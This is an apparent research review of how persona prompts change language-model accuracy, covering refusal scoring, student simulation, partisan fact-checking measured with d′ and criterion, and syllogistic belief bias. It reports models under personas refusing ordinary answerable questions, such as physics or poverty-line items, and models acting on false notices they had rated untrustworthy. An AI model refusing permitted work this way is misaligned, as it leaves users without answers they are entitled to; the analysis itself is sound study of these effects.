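| Don't refuse to answer | 48% | 51% |
| Make no stereotypical assumptions about the role | 35% | 40% |
| Treat the role as being as competent as any human | 25% | 59% |
| Make every effort, within the scope of the role | 39% | 83% |
| Give the persona a matching profession | 6% | 1% |

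They describe the general instructions as having little or no effect, but "unreliable" may be more accurate. Telling the model to treat the role as competent nearly halved the drop in accuracy for the disabled persona but slightly increased it for the religious one. Accuracy on individual subjects changed even more erratically, partly because some had only about 100 questions.

Adding a profession to the persona reduced the accuracy drop in almost every case. For example, the model played a physically disabled historian for history questions and a physically disabled lawyer for legal ones, rather than just a physically disabled person. The results are good evidence that the model was imitating incompetence. If the disability itself had disrupted the model's reasoning, the historian should have done worse too. Instead, the historian did nearly as well as an able-bodied historian, presumably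 because a historian is a character who would know the answer. Calling the persona "an expert in the subject" was less effective, leaving drops of 50% and 20%.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that adding a profession to a persona is a limited remedy, because someone has to know in advance what expertise a question needs. Using it as a diagnostic takes little effort, and it would work for political personas too. A researcher could give a model the gun-control tables twice, once with a conservative persona and once with a conservative statistician persona. If the model makes far fewer errors as the statistician on both versions of the table, it was probably acting out a lack of skill as the plain conservative.

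### How to score a refusal

Many of the errors in the 2023 experiment were refusals. When playing a religious person, ChatGPT-3.5 refused to answer a physics question on the grounds that its expertise was in matters of faith. When playing an atheist, it refused to answer a question about the poverty line on the grounds that it didn't believe a higher power had drawn the line. Refusals made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors, 49% of the religious persona's and 35% of the atheist's, but less than 11% for the political, racial and gender personas.

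These shares affect how the headline accuracy losses should be interpreted. Suppose the "Human" persona answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the disabled persona 39, a drop of 35%. Of the disabled persona's 61 errors, 58%, or about 35, are refusals. It therefore got 39 of the 65 questions it answered right, or 60%, the same accuracy as "Human". On these assumed figures, refusals account for the whole loss. The same calculation for the religious persona gives 56% accuracy on answered questions, so a small loss remains.

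Simply dropping the refusals can mislead as well, because models may not refuse at random. Take 50 easy and 50 hard questions. The baseline model answers all of them and gets 45 easy and 35 hard ones right. Under a persona, the same model declines 30 of the hard questions. It gets 40 of the 50 easy ones right and 12 of the 20 hard ones it answers. Suppose the baseline got 14 of those 20 right. There are now three ways to compare them:

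| Scoring rule | Baseline | Persona | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count refusals as errors | 80 of 100 (80%) | 52 of 100 (52%) | 28 points |
| Drop the persona's refusals | 80 of 100 (80%) | 52 of 70 (74%) | 6 points |
| Compare only the questions both answered | 59 of 70 (84%) | 52 of 70 (74%) | 10 points |

Counting refusals as errors mixes unwillingness with bad reasoning. Dropping them removes hard questions from the persona's score but not from the baseline's, which hides part of the loss. Comparing accuracy on shared questions is the fairest test of reasoning, but it covers only the 70 questions the persona answered. The persona could have got anywhere from none to all of the other 30 right, so its accuracy on the full set could have been between 52% and 82%. A study should report the refusal rate next to the accuracy on shared questions.

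Gupta and colleagues used the last rule for their five main pairs of personas. The differences shrank where refusals had been common, as expected from the calculation above, but some large ones remained. The Trump supporter was 39% less accurate than the Obama supporter in college mathematics. This is the most striking of many comparisons, and it comes from one run of one instruction on at most 99 questions. If the Obama supporter got 35 of them right, the gap is about 14 questions. The general finding that some loss remains is more credible than the 39% figure.

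A model can also portray the same ignorance by refusing to answer or by guessing, and the two get different scores. On 30 multiple-choice questions with four options each, a persona that says it doesn't know scores zero, while one that picks at random gets about seven or eight right. A model that switches from refusing to guessing will therefore appear to reason better.

Unfinished answers cause the same problem. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,055 programming problems, with and without a description of the user as a developer of a given nationality, gender and experience. The models themselves weren't playing a role. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, often ran out of space before it finished. The researchers permanently excluded 3,928 of its 20,045 outputs, three-quarters of them on hard problems. They excluded 275 outputs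 from the condition with no description and an average of about 203 from each of the 18 conditions with one.

If the model had been right on 90% of its finished programs in every condition, excluding the unfinished ones would show no effect of the description, while counting them as failures would give 67% without a description and 73% with one. With unfinished outputs excluded, GPT-OSS-120B did 3.4 to 5.7% better with a description. Gemini 2.5 Pro did 1.5 points worse on average, but the researchers regenerated any output that failed. Effects this small could easily depend on the scoring rule.

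Refusal rates also vary with the subject. According to *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models under persona prompts wrongly refused 1.4% of problems that asked whether one sentence follows from another, 5.6% of requests to rate politeness, and 14.7% of requests to rate offensiveness. The rate for offensiveness ranged from 0 to 87% between models. A model with a persona may therefore answer nearly every mathematics question and still refuse many political ones. If refusals are counted as errors, accuracy would then fall only on political problems, which would look much like an effect of the persona's politics.

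### Names, favourite colours and expertise

Before measuring how personas affect accuracy, Luz de Araujo and colleagues set out three requirements. An expert persona should not lower a model's accuracy in the persona's field. An irrelevant detail, such as a name, should not change accuracy. A relevant attribute, such as level of education, should change accuracy in the expected direction. They defined a metric for each requirement. Let M(p,T) be the accuracy of persona p on task T.

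**Expertise advantage: Adv(p,T) = M(p,T) − M(no persona,T)**

**Robustness: Rob(T) = the lowest Adv(p,T) among the irrelevant personas**

**Fidelity: Fid(T) = Kendall's τ between the expected and observed order of the personas**

Suppose a model scores 80% on algebra without a persona. If it scores 83% as an expert in algebra, the expertise advantage is 3 points. If it scores between 74% and 81% under twelve different names, its robustness is −6 points, the lowest of those scores minus the score without a persona. Ideally, robustness is zero.

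Kendall's τ is the number of persona pairs in the expected order minus the number in the reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. The six education levels, from "uneducated" to graduate level, form 15 pairs. If 12 are in the expected order and 3 are reversed, τ is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. It ranges from 1, when accuracy rises with every level, to −1, when accuracy falls with every level. Because τ depends only on order, a model whose accuracy rises half a point per level has the same fidelity as one whose accuracy rises ten points per level.

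The nine models came from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families and ranged from 2 to 72 billion parameters. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions, mostly in mathematics, science, law and logic. Unlike the 2023 instructions, the basic prompt only described the persona and did not tell the model to mirror anyone's abilities.

Expert personas met the requirement of doing at least as well as no persona, allowing for chance, on 78 to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Names and colours did much worse, with the drops of almost 30 points already mentioned. Counting only the worst result explains little of that, because if names moved accuracy purely at random, with a standard deviation of one point, the worst of twelve would typically fall only about 1.6 points below the baseline.

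Larger models were no more robust. The researchers tried telling the models that irrelevant attributes should not affect their answers. They also tried having a model answer without a persona, then revise the answer as the persona. Both methods helped only the two models with 70 billion parameters or more and made the smaller ones worse. Revising an answer also tended to weaken the effect of education level, even in the largest models, probably because the first answer anchored the second.

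Education had a surprisingly small effect. Across all models and tasks, each step up added about 0.7 points of accuracy, or roughly 3.5 points over the five steps from "uneducated" to graduate level. In the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy usually rose with education level, while the Qwen models and the smaller ones mostly showed no clear order. A real person without schooling would fail nearly all of these questions, so the models were evidently not seriously portraying such a person. An irrelevant colour in the persona could occasionally lower accuracy far more than a lack of education did.

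More recent models gave similar results. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each model answered each question 25 times under each prompt. Some prompts described a world-class expert in a field. Others described a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, or a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

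No expert persona reliably helped on the science questions, even when the expertise matched the subject. On MMLU-Pro, the expert personas helped only Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gained 8.9 points with the engineering expert. The low-knowledge personas often lowered accuracy. On the science questions, o4-mini did worse under all three, and GPT-4o did worse as the four-year-old. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 9.8 points as the young child, which Basil and colleagues consider a quirk of that model. With so many combinations of model and prompt, one such odd result is not very surprising.

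Experts with doctorates in the field get these questions right 65% of the time, but a four-year-old could only guess, so any model that fully played the role would score at chance. The uneven drops in accuracy suggest that the models generally kept using knowledge a four-year-old would not have.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also refused to answer some questions, similar to the 2023 results. When told that it was an expert in an unrelated field, it declined an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts at each question (42%), usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. Counting refusals as errors would therefore cap its accuracy at 58%. But the refusals show the model following its role rather than reasoning badly, since an economist could sensibly decline a physics question.

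Personas that describe a temperament can also lower accuracy, although they imply nothing about knowledge. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) reports that personality personas helped models follow instructions but often made them worse at reasoning and mathematics. In models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, personas low in openness or extraversion consistently reduced accuracy on reasoning tasks. These losses are hard to attribute to motivated reasoning, because being introverted gives a person no reason to prefer one answer to an algebra problem over another.

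### Playing a weak pupil

Researchers who use language models to simulate students want the models to make mistakes, but have struggled to get the kind a real student would make. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this the competence paradox in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*. Because a capable model cannot "unknow" the solution, its mistakes may look like small departures from an expert's reasoning rather than a child's consistent misunderstanding.

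The largest test is Balog and Bakken's *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (August 2026). They collected 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils, aged roughly 8 to 11, to 750 questions about short texts. They set aside half the classes to measure how much real pupils vary. For each of the 1,198 pupils in the other half, they had a model answer the same questions the pupil had answered. They prompted the model to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old and told it that the pupil might not always be correct.

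The real pupils answered 68.7% of questions correctly. The six models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. The more capable Gemini model's scores were further from the children's than the lighter one's, and translating the prompt into Norwegian made almost no difference. The simulated pupils' scores also varied too little. Nearly all were close to perfect, so even random guessing produced a spread more like that of the real class.

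Balog and Bakken then asked for mistakes directly, with a new prompt describing a below-average reader who gets only about two out of three questions right. Llama-3.3-70B still scored about 96%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed the prompt and came within 7.3 points of the real pupils' average, but it did not make its mistakes on the questions that real pupils found hard. Its success rates across questions correlated at only 0.34 with the pupils' rates, whereas the rates for two halves of the pupil group correlated at 0.90 with each other.

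They had more success by withholding information. The model read the text, noted at most four facts, and then answered the questions from those notes alone. This brought all six models within 3 to 13 points of the pupils' average. For the two models the researchers examined further, keeping four random facts from a pool of twelve worked about as well as keeping the four most important. These errors arise because the model lacks information it needs, so they reveal little about how a role affects reasoning.

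In November 2026, Xu and colleagues studied simulated pupils with much more detailed instructions. One of them, Raphael, is supposed to always subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column, which gives 351 for 325 − 74 instead of 251. In the transcripts, he sometimes gave the right answer to a new problem or told the teacher exactly where his method went wrong. To measure how often these slips recur, the researchers took the teacher's question that preceded each one and put it to five model configurations, three times each, either alone or with the preceding conversation in one of three forms.

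Adding a conversation made slips more likely in most cases. GPT-5.3-chat, which had produced the original slips, slipped again in 61.7% of the subtraction cases when given only the question and in 70 to 90% when also given a conversation. In a science scenario, the rates were 21.6% with the question alone and 33 to 47% with a conversation. Xu and colleagues chose questions that GPT-5.3-chat had already failed, so these are not general error rates, and comparisons with the other models put GPT-5.3-chat at a disadvantage. Four language models judged most of the answers, and a manual check of about 200 of their verdicts agreed with 81% of them.

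More capable models generally slipped less. This seems to contradict Balog and Bakken, who found that more capable models were less like children. The prompts probably explain the difference. "Act like a fifth-grader" doesn't specify what a fifth-grader doesn't know, and a capable model apparently treats very little as unknown. Raphael's instructions specify his mistake and even some of his replies, and a capable model follows detailed instructions better. More reasoning did not help. In conversations, GPT-5.5 slipped slightly more often with high reasoning effort than with none.

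Playing a persona can also make a model score lower than the people it imitates. *HACHIMI-II* used one model, Qwen3.5-397B, to play students and compared the results with real students' records. On a Brazilian science exam, the real students averaged 39% and the model scored about 82%. On Chinese third-grade mathematics, the real pupils averaged 83% and the model only about 50%. Its scores barely changed with the students it played. On the Brazilian exam, it scored 83% when playing either the weakest third of students, who scored 22%, or the strongest third, who scored 61%. Every method compared gave the model a role, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall in mathematics came from the persona and how much from errors the model would have made anyway.

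The researchers did much better by asking the model to predict, in the third person, what a particular pupil would do next. The model used the pupil's earlier answers to work out where the pupil would probably go wrong, and a fixed set of rules then required an error at that step. Average accuracy was 83% on the Chinese questions and 38% on the Brazilian ones, very close to the real figures. Knowing the right answer is an advantage with this method because the model needs it to predict where the pupil will depart from it.

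Prediction of this kind is also a problem for studies of partisan personas. As with a memorised gun-control experiment, a model could read the table correctly and still give the wrong answer, because it treats "You are a lifelong Republican" as a request to predict a Republican's mistakes.

### Reading a null result and a loss

Suppose a model given a Republican persona reads 98% of gun-control tables correctly, whichever side the data support. The persona may have left the model's reasoning intact, or the model may have barely adopted the persona. Asking for the persona's opinion on gun control, without a table, helps to distinguish these explanations. If the opinion matches the baseline model's, the high accuracy is not evidence about how personas affect reasoning. If the opinion is firmly Republican, the model has adopted the character's views without making the character's mistakes. The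 pupil experiments suggest that this may be common in strong models, since they readily take on a role and still answer correctly.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the experiment. A company that gives its assistant a persona mainly wants the answers to stay correct, so an unchanged score is good news whatever the reason. Someone who wants to use the model as a stand-in for real voters learns that it doesn't make their errors. Neither learns whether the model would reason in a partisan way if it adopted the persona more fully. A stronger instruction might answer that, but it could also lead the model to act out the persona just to comply, as models did in 2023.

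When a persona lowers a model's accuracy, the first comparison should be with several personas that give only a name or a favourite colour, on the same problems. If the Republican persona loses 4 points and the name personas lose between 1 and 5, its politics probably did not cause the drop. If it loses 20 points on chemistry and the name personas lose 2, the model is probably portraying someone who is bad at chemistry, and adding a profession to the persona should remove most of the loss.

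The pattern of errors also helps. Yuan and colleagues propose that a simulated learner's mistakes should follow from a stated gap in knowledge, stay the same when the problem is reworded, and disappear on problems the gap doesn't affect. A model playing a person with poor arithmetic should fail at long division in any wording and still pass a vocabulary test. If a model is only filling a quota of errors, as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite seems to have done, its errors won't follow this pattern. Few persona experiments state what the character is supposed to know, which makes the pattern hard to check afterwards. Researchers can fix this by writing the character's education and skills into the prompt and keeping them identical for the Republican and Democratic personas.

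## Judging whether news and political claims are true

Researchers often test personas by asking whether a news headline or a politician's claim is true, because headlines, unlike chemistry questions, usually favor a political side, and fact-checkers have judged thousands of them. Researchers give the persona a mix of true and false items, some good for Democrats and some good for Republicans. The persona answers "true" or "false" or rates each item on a scale.

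Unlike a table of crime figures, which contains everything needed to answer the question, a headline usually doesn't include enough information to judge whether it is true. The model has to rely on what it learned in training or on how plausible the headline sounds. The task therefore tests knowledge as much as reasoning, which makes the errors harder to interpret.

Researchers also have to establish which party each item favours. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) collected 200 recent political headlines, half of them false, and had 356 Americans rate how good each would be for either party if it were true. They dropped 43 headlines that favoured neither side and drew 33 from each combination of favoured party and truth (true or false).

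A headline is a congruent problem when the persona would welcome the correct answer. For a Republican persona, the congruent problems are true headlines that favour Republicans and false headlines that favour Democrats. A false headline that favours Republicans is not congruent, because the persona would not welcome the correct answer, "false". Below, a "favourable" headline is one that would be good for the persona's party if it were true.

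### Discernment and the threshold for belief

The simplest score is discernment, which is average belief in true items minus average belief in false ones. A persona that rates true headlines at 7 out of 10 and false ones at 4 has a discernment of 3. With yes-or-no answers, discernment is the share of true items the persona calls true minus the share of false items it calls true. A persona that believes every item or none of them scores zero.

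Plain accuracy mixes two things, as *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of warning labels on images, points out: the ability to tell true from false and a general readiness to say "true". Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception, separates them. It assumes that each item gives the judge some impression of truth, which tends to be stronger for true items, and that the judge says "true" whenever the impression passes a threshold. If the impressions follow two normal curves of equal width, one for true items and one for false ones, then:

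**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]**

H is the share of true items that the persona calls true, and F is the share of false items that it calls true. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The first measure, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The second, the criterion c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres. The persona leans towards answering "true" when c is negative and "false" when c is positive.

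Here is an invented example in which a Republican persona judges 100 headlines of each kind:

| | True headlines called true | False headlines called true | Accuracy | Discernment | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona, all headlines | 84% | 16% | 84% | 68 points | 2.0 | 0 |
| Persona, favourable headlines | 93% | 31% | 81% | 62 points | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Persona, unfavourable headlines | 69% | 7% | 81% | 62 points | 2.0 | +0.5 |

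For the favourable headlines, z(93%) = 1.48 and z(31%) = −0.50, so d′ = 1.48 + 0.50 ≈ 2.0 and c = −½(1.48 − 0.50) ≈ −0.5. With the persona, the model accepts more of the favourable headlines, both true and false, and fewer of the unfavourable ones. It separates true from false as well as it did without the persona, but has a lower threshold for accepting news that suits the persona's party.

The persona is 81% accurate on both favourable and unfavourable headlines, so comparing those two figures would miss its bias. The bias shows up in the congruence gap, because the persona is right 93% of the time when the correct answer suits its party and 69% of the time when it doesn't. Simple discernment falls from 68 to 62 points even though d′ stays the same, so a small drop in discernment does not prove that the persona has become worse at telling true from false.

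A threshold shift alone doesn't show what caused it. People with different prior beliefs can reasonably demand different amounts of evidence for the same headline. Opinion reproduction also shifts the threshold, but it should lower d′ as well. Suppose the persona gives its party's answer on 30% of headlines and judges the rest as the baseline model would. It will then accept 89% of true favourable headlines and 41% of false ones. The criterion is again −0.5, but d′ is only 1.4. The lower d′ helps to distinguish opinion reproduction from a shift in threshold alone, although a persona that had lost some knowledge would also have a lower d′.

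A strong model may accept none of the false headlines, which makes z infinite and therefore d′ infinite too. A common remedy is to add half an item to each count, but using harder headlines is better.

Party loyalty seems mostly to shift people's threshold for believing a claim. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* found that a statement's fit with a person's politics had an effect of about 0.66 on overall belief but only about 0.08 on discernment, the ability to tell true statements from false ones. People were slightly better at this when the statements fit their politics. A persona that imitates partisans well should therefore believe more of its own side's claims, true and false alike, without becoming much worse at telling them apart.

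### Partisan groups judging claims

In *Mind the (Belief) Gap*, Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea (2025) had groups of four language-model agents discuss whether political claims were true. They prompted each agent to assume it was a Democrat or a Republican, and in the main experiment all four belonged to the same party. The agents first judged each claim separately, then tried to convince one another, then considered the others' views with an open mind, and finally judged the claim again.

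The agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3-70B or Qwen-2.5-72B, all now old models. They judged 5,000 short claims from LIAR, a collection of statements that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated, and 5,000 longer texts about US elections. Half the items in each set were true. Accuracy fell after the discussion for all three models and in both sets, which Borah and colleagues compare to an echo chamber.

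They then tried an accuracy nudge. After the first round, a message told the agents that their task was to determine accurately whether the information was true, and to avoid letting their political affiliation influence them. The table shows accuracy after the discussion:

| Model and items | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats, nudged | Republicans, nudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, LIAR | 62.2% | 64.3% | 70.6% | 65.2% |
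| GPT-3.5, election news | 53.4% | 56.0% | 62.2% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3, LIAR | 38.8% | 33.7% | 49.5% | 41.3% |
| Llama-3, election news | 50.0% | 41.8% | 50.7% | 48.6% |
| Qwen-2.5, LIAR | 37.2% | 36.9% | 47.2% | 43.5% |
| Qwen-2.5, election news | 42.9% | 41.9% | 56.9% | 48.6% |

Oddly, many of these scores are below the 50% that guessing would give. A general lean towards "true" or "false" can't explain this, since an agent that calls every claim true still gets half of a balanced set right. Either the agents believed more of the false claims than of the true ones, or many of their replies were unusable and counted as errors. The second explanation seems more likely. If Qwen's agents were right on 60% of the claims they answered, unusable replies on 38% of all claims would lower their score to 37%. Borah and colleagues do not report how many replies were unusable, so the scores for Llama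 and Qwen are hard to interpret.

It is also unclear how much of the fall in accuracy came from the personas, because the study had no group of agents without a party, and agents who try to convince one another might do worse whatever their politics. Groups of two Democrats and two Republicans ended up more accurate than either single-party group in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 14 points, so the mix of parties probably matters. But those comparisons don't measure the effect of having a party persona rather than none. The researchers also didn't split the results by which party each claim helped, so nobody can calculate a congruence gap or a criterion from them.

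The prompt also encouraged the agents to reproduce their persona's opinions, because it asked them to decide "Based on your background as" a Democrat or Republican whether the claim was true. The nudge removed that encouragement, which may be why it raised accuracy in every row of the table, by 0.7 to 14 points.

Another remedy did better than the nudge in nine of the twelve comparisons. The researchers told each agent that it had strongly agreed with twenty survey statements, such as being able to empathise with people whatever their political beliefs, which made it what they call a global political citizen. Accuracy rose by 2 to 17 points, although none of the statements was an instruction to check facts. The most likely reason is that the statements weakened the partisan role. The 37% improvement reported in the abstract appears to be relative, since Llama's average accuracy rose from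 41% to 57%.

Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean better discernment, because accuracy also rises when a badly placed threshold moves closer to the middle. A warning can make a model more cautious but worse at telling genuine messages from false ones. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models with no persona 196 false notices, such as requests for payments or passwords, along with genuine counterparts, and recorded whether the models carried out each request. A warning cut the share of false notices that Gemini-3.6-Flash acted on from 29% to 7%, but it also cut the share of genuine ones from 89% to 48%. If acting on a notice counts as answering "true", d′ fell from 1.8 to 1.4 and c rose from −0.3 to +0.8.

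Kanaan and colleagues also had the models rate each notice's credibility before acting. Without a warning, the five models acted on 27 to 99% of the false notices they had just rated as untrustworthy. A model's stated judgment of a claim is therefore weak evidence of how it will act on that claim, and an answer of "true" or "false" given under a persona may be even weaker evidence.

### Choosing whom to ask

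Borah and colleagues ran a second experiment in which political agreement should have been irrelevant. An agent with political views had to say whether short sentences fitted a pattern called "Merlin". It first observed four sources and learned how often each shared its politics and how often each was right about Merlin. It then answered a question itself, chose one of two sources to consult, and could revise its answer.

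In the key trials, agents chose between a source that agreed with their politics 80% of the time but was right about Merlin only 50% of the time, and one that agreed 20% of the time but was right 80% of the time. They chose the politically similar source in 72% of these trials with GPT-3.5, 83% with Qwen and 89% with Llama. The experiment is based on an earlier one by Marks and colleagues, which found a similar preference in people.

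The label "Merlin" has no meaning. Borah and colleagues had GPT-4o write sentences and then assigned the labels at random, so the agents had no rule to discover. The task can therefore measure whether an agent takes advice from the source with the better record, which is clearly the correct choice, but not whether politics makes a model worse at learning patterns. An agent that chose sources as Llama did and always followed their advice would be right on about 53% of these trials, compared with 80% if it always asked the more accurate source.

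The labels may not be as random as described. Of the 25 examples printed in the paper, 22 fit the rule that a sentence is labelled true if it begins with "The" or "A" and false otherwise. Agents could have learned this rule, but that would not explain why they preferred sources that shared their politics.

An agent that couldn't tell which source was more accurate should have chosen each about half the time, so confusion alone can't explain the preference. However, the sources differed by 60 points in political agreement and by only 30 in accuracy, which made the political difference easier to notice. A fairer test would make the two differences equal.

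Here the nudge was an instruction to choose the source more likely to be right about Merlin. The share choosing the similar source fell from 83% to 65% with Qwen and from 72% to 67% with GPT-3.5, but it barely changed with Llama. The global citizen description, which had worked best for judging claims, raised the share to 95% with Qwen and 91% with Llama. Perhaps it made politics more prominent in a nonpolitical task.

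### Resembling people and being right

A persona can closely reproduce human judgements without being accurate. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compared models with 522 Americans who had rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. For each rating, a model received the same headline and a description of the person, including their political affiliation. If the person had also seen an AI-generated label such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate", the model received that too.

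People rated politically neutral headlines highest on the 0–10 scale. They rated headlines that leaned their own way 0.70 points lower than neutral ones and headlines that leaned the other way 1.20 points lower, a gap of 0.50 points. The gap was 0.43 with GPT-5.2, 0.18 with Gemma 2 9B and almost zero with Llama 3.2 3B.

GPT-5.2 also came closest to people in how much the credibility labels changed its ratings. The labels changed Llama's ratings far more than people's. They explained about 17% of the variation in Llama's ratings that other factors left unexplained, compared with 0.3% for people's ratings.

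None of this measures accuracy, because the researchers did not compare the ratings with whether the headlines were true. One persona could rate true headlines 8 on average and false ones 2, while another rates both 5. If each added half a point to headlines that favor its own side, both would match the human gap almost exactly, even though only the first can tell true headlines from false ones. A gap in average ratings is therefore similar to a shift in c and can't be used to estimate d′.

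A high rating for a false headline could be correct here, because the model's task was to predict how a particular kind of person would rate it. To learn whether personas impair judgement, a researcher would need to separate the true headlines from the false ones and ask the model for its best assessment of the facts.

### Problems with the answer key

**Memorised fact-checks.** Fact-checkers publish their verdicts online, so a model may have memorised them, just as it may have memorised the gun-control experiment, though its memory is incomplete. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. When standard models had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings without outside information, they scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, where 1 is perfect. With summaries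 of fact-checks that included the verdicts, the best reached 0.9.

Those models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may have memorized more. Choosing among six ratings is also much harder than choosing between true and false. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3 classified nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims correctly as true or false.

Using claims about events after the model's training ended only partly prevents it from answering from memory. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that models could often settle newly fact-checked claims from facts they already had, because the claims concerned older events or combined several older facts. Researchers can at least compare each persona with the baseline separately on old and new claims. If the persona denies only claims that the baseline model gets right from memory, the role is overriding recall rather than causing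 an error in weighing evidence.

**Disputed labels.** LIAR contains a statement by Donald Trump that gross domestic product had been below zero, followed by "Its never below zero." PolitiFact gave it the lowest rating, "Pants on Fire", because economic growth had often been negative. But the last sentence is literally true, since a country's total output can't be negative. To call the statement false, a model has to work out what Trump meant and which part the rating covers.

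Borah and colleagues had to reduce six ratings to two, so they counted "half-true" as true and "barely true" as false. These ratings are adjacent, and a reasonable judge could confuse them. Testing only the clearest cases would make the labels more reliable but the claims easier to judge. A different problem with their election set is that a single label may cover a long passage. One example marked as real is mostly commentary on how to win conservatives' support for foreign aid.

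Artificial misinformation also needs checking, because it may be true. Kanaan and colleagues generated thousands of supposedly misleading stories and had two people examine 150 that had passed an automated filter. They found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false, so a persona that believed these stories would mostly have been right. However, the checkers often disagreed about which stories were true and which were unverifiable.

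**Unequal difficulty.** Suppose the false headlines that favour Republicans are more obviously false than those that favour Democrats. Every judge will then accept more of the pro-Democratic ones, so a Democratic persona will look gullible about news that favours its own party, while a Republican persona will look careful. As with a model's fixed political lean, most of this effect cancels out when both personas judge the same headlines.

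It is still difficult to say that one persona judges news better than the other. The human evidence is mixed. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* reports a difference, but *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* describes studies that disagree and notes that many of them used news items the researchers had selected. Fact-checkers also choose which claims to check. If a Republican persona has a lower d′, the model may be reproducing a real difference, repeating a stereotype or doing poorly on the particular items.

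**Gaps in the persona's knowledge.** Imitated incompetence can be one-sided if a model portrays a partisan as someone who follows only one side's news. The persona would then do worse on true headlines that are unfavourable to its side. He et al. deliberately built something similar by giving GPT-5.1 a left-leaning or right-leaning persona and restricting its web searches mainly to news outlets on the same side. The left-leaning fact-checker labelled 88 to 91% of true headlines and 90 to 91% of false ones correctly. The right-leaning one labelled 80 to 86% of true headlines and 85 to 91% of false ones correctly.

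The sources and the persona changed together, so either could have caused the difference. Both fact-checkers could also answer "unverifiable", so some of their errors were abstentions. Giving every persona the same articles would separate the effect of the persona from the effect of the sources. When the persona has no articles, testing it on headlines about sport or local news can show whether it is simply less well informed.

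### A party label on the speaker

Some experiments mention a political party without giving the model a persona. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, asked four models to judge 3,547 claims from the LIAR dataset, with and without naming the party of the politician who made each one. Naming the party raised GPT-4's accuracy from 67.7% to 69.6% and lowered GPT-3.5's from 64.5% to 59.7%. Gemini's stayed at 62.2%.

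With the party shown, Llama-2-70b's response rate fell from 73% to 4%. It answered only about 23 of the 1,440 Democratic claims, so the rise in its accuracy on them from 48% to 74% means very little.

A speaker's party is information about the claim, unlike a persona, which is an instruction about who is judging it. Party helps predict whether claims in this set are true, since about 62% of the Republicans' claims were false, compared with 44% of the Democrats'. A model that called every Democratic claim true and every Republican claim false would be right 59% of the time without reading any of them. That would be a poor way to check facts, but it would not show that the model favored one party.

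In Borah and colleagues' LIAR experiment, the prompt named the speaker of each claim and gave the agent a party. If a Republican agent judged a claim by Trump to be true, the reason could have been the claim's political content, its speaker or the model's knowledge that the claim was true. Removing the speakers' names is the easiest solution. To study how the speaker affects judgments, a researcher can instead attribute the same claim to a Democrat in one prompt and a Republican in another, and give both prompts to each persona.

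## Judging whether an argument is logically valid

A syllogism is a short argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion has to be true whenever the premises are, so its validity, unlike the truth of a headline, can be judged without outside information. Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019) give an example in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*. Its premises are that anything made from plants is healthy and that cigarettes come from plants, and its conclusion is that cigarettes are healthy. The conclusion is false, but the argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. Replacing "cigarettes" with "salads" makes the conclusion easier to believe but doesn't change the argument's validity.

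Validity depends only on an argument's form, so a program can check it without knowing anything about the argument's subject. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) built one for a competition on syllogisms run by SemEval, a series of shared tests for language technology. Their program reduced each argument to its form, looked the form up in a list of the 24 valid ones, and got a perfect score on the basic English task. The only real dispute about the correct answers concerns nine of those forms, which are valid only if the categories have members, and test writers can leave those nine out.

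People often accept an argument because they believe its conclusion, or reject it because they don't. Psychologists call this belief bias. Since liberals and conservatives believe different things, this bias should make them disagree about which political arguments are valid.

### Four arguments for one persona

Take a model with a lifelong Republican persona, and suppose that the character thinks gun bans raise crime. "Torp" is a made-up word, so the persona has no reason to dispute a premise. The last three columns show how often each kind of reasoner would call the argument valid:

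| Argument | Sound reasoner | Opinion reproducer | Partly biased reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid, congenial:** All gun bans are torps. All torps raise crime. Therefore, all gun bans raise crime. | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| **Invalid, congenial:** All gun bans are torps. All things that raise crime are torps. Therefore, all gun bans raise crime. | 0% | 100% | 31% |
| **Valid, uncongenial:** All gun bans are torps. All torps reduce crime. Therefore, all gun bans reduce crime. | 100% | 0% | 69% |
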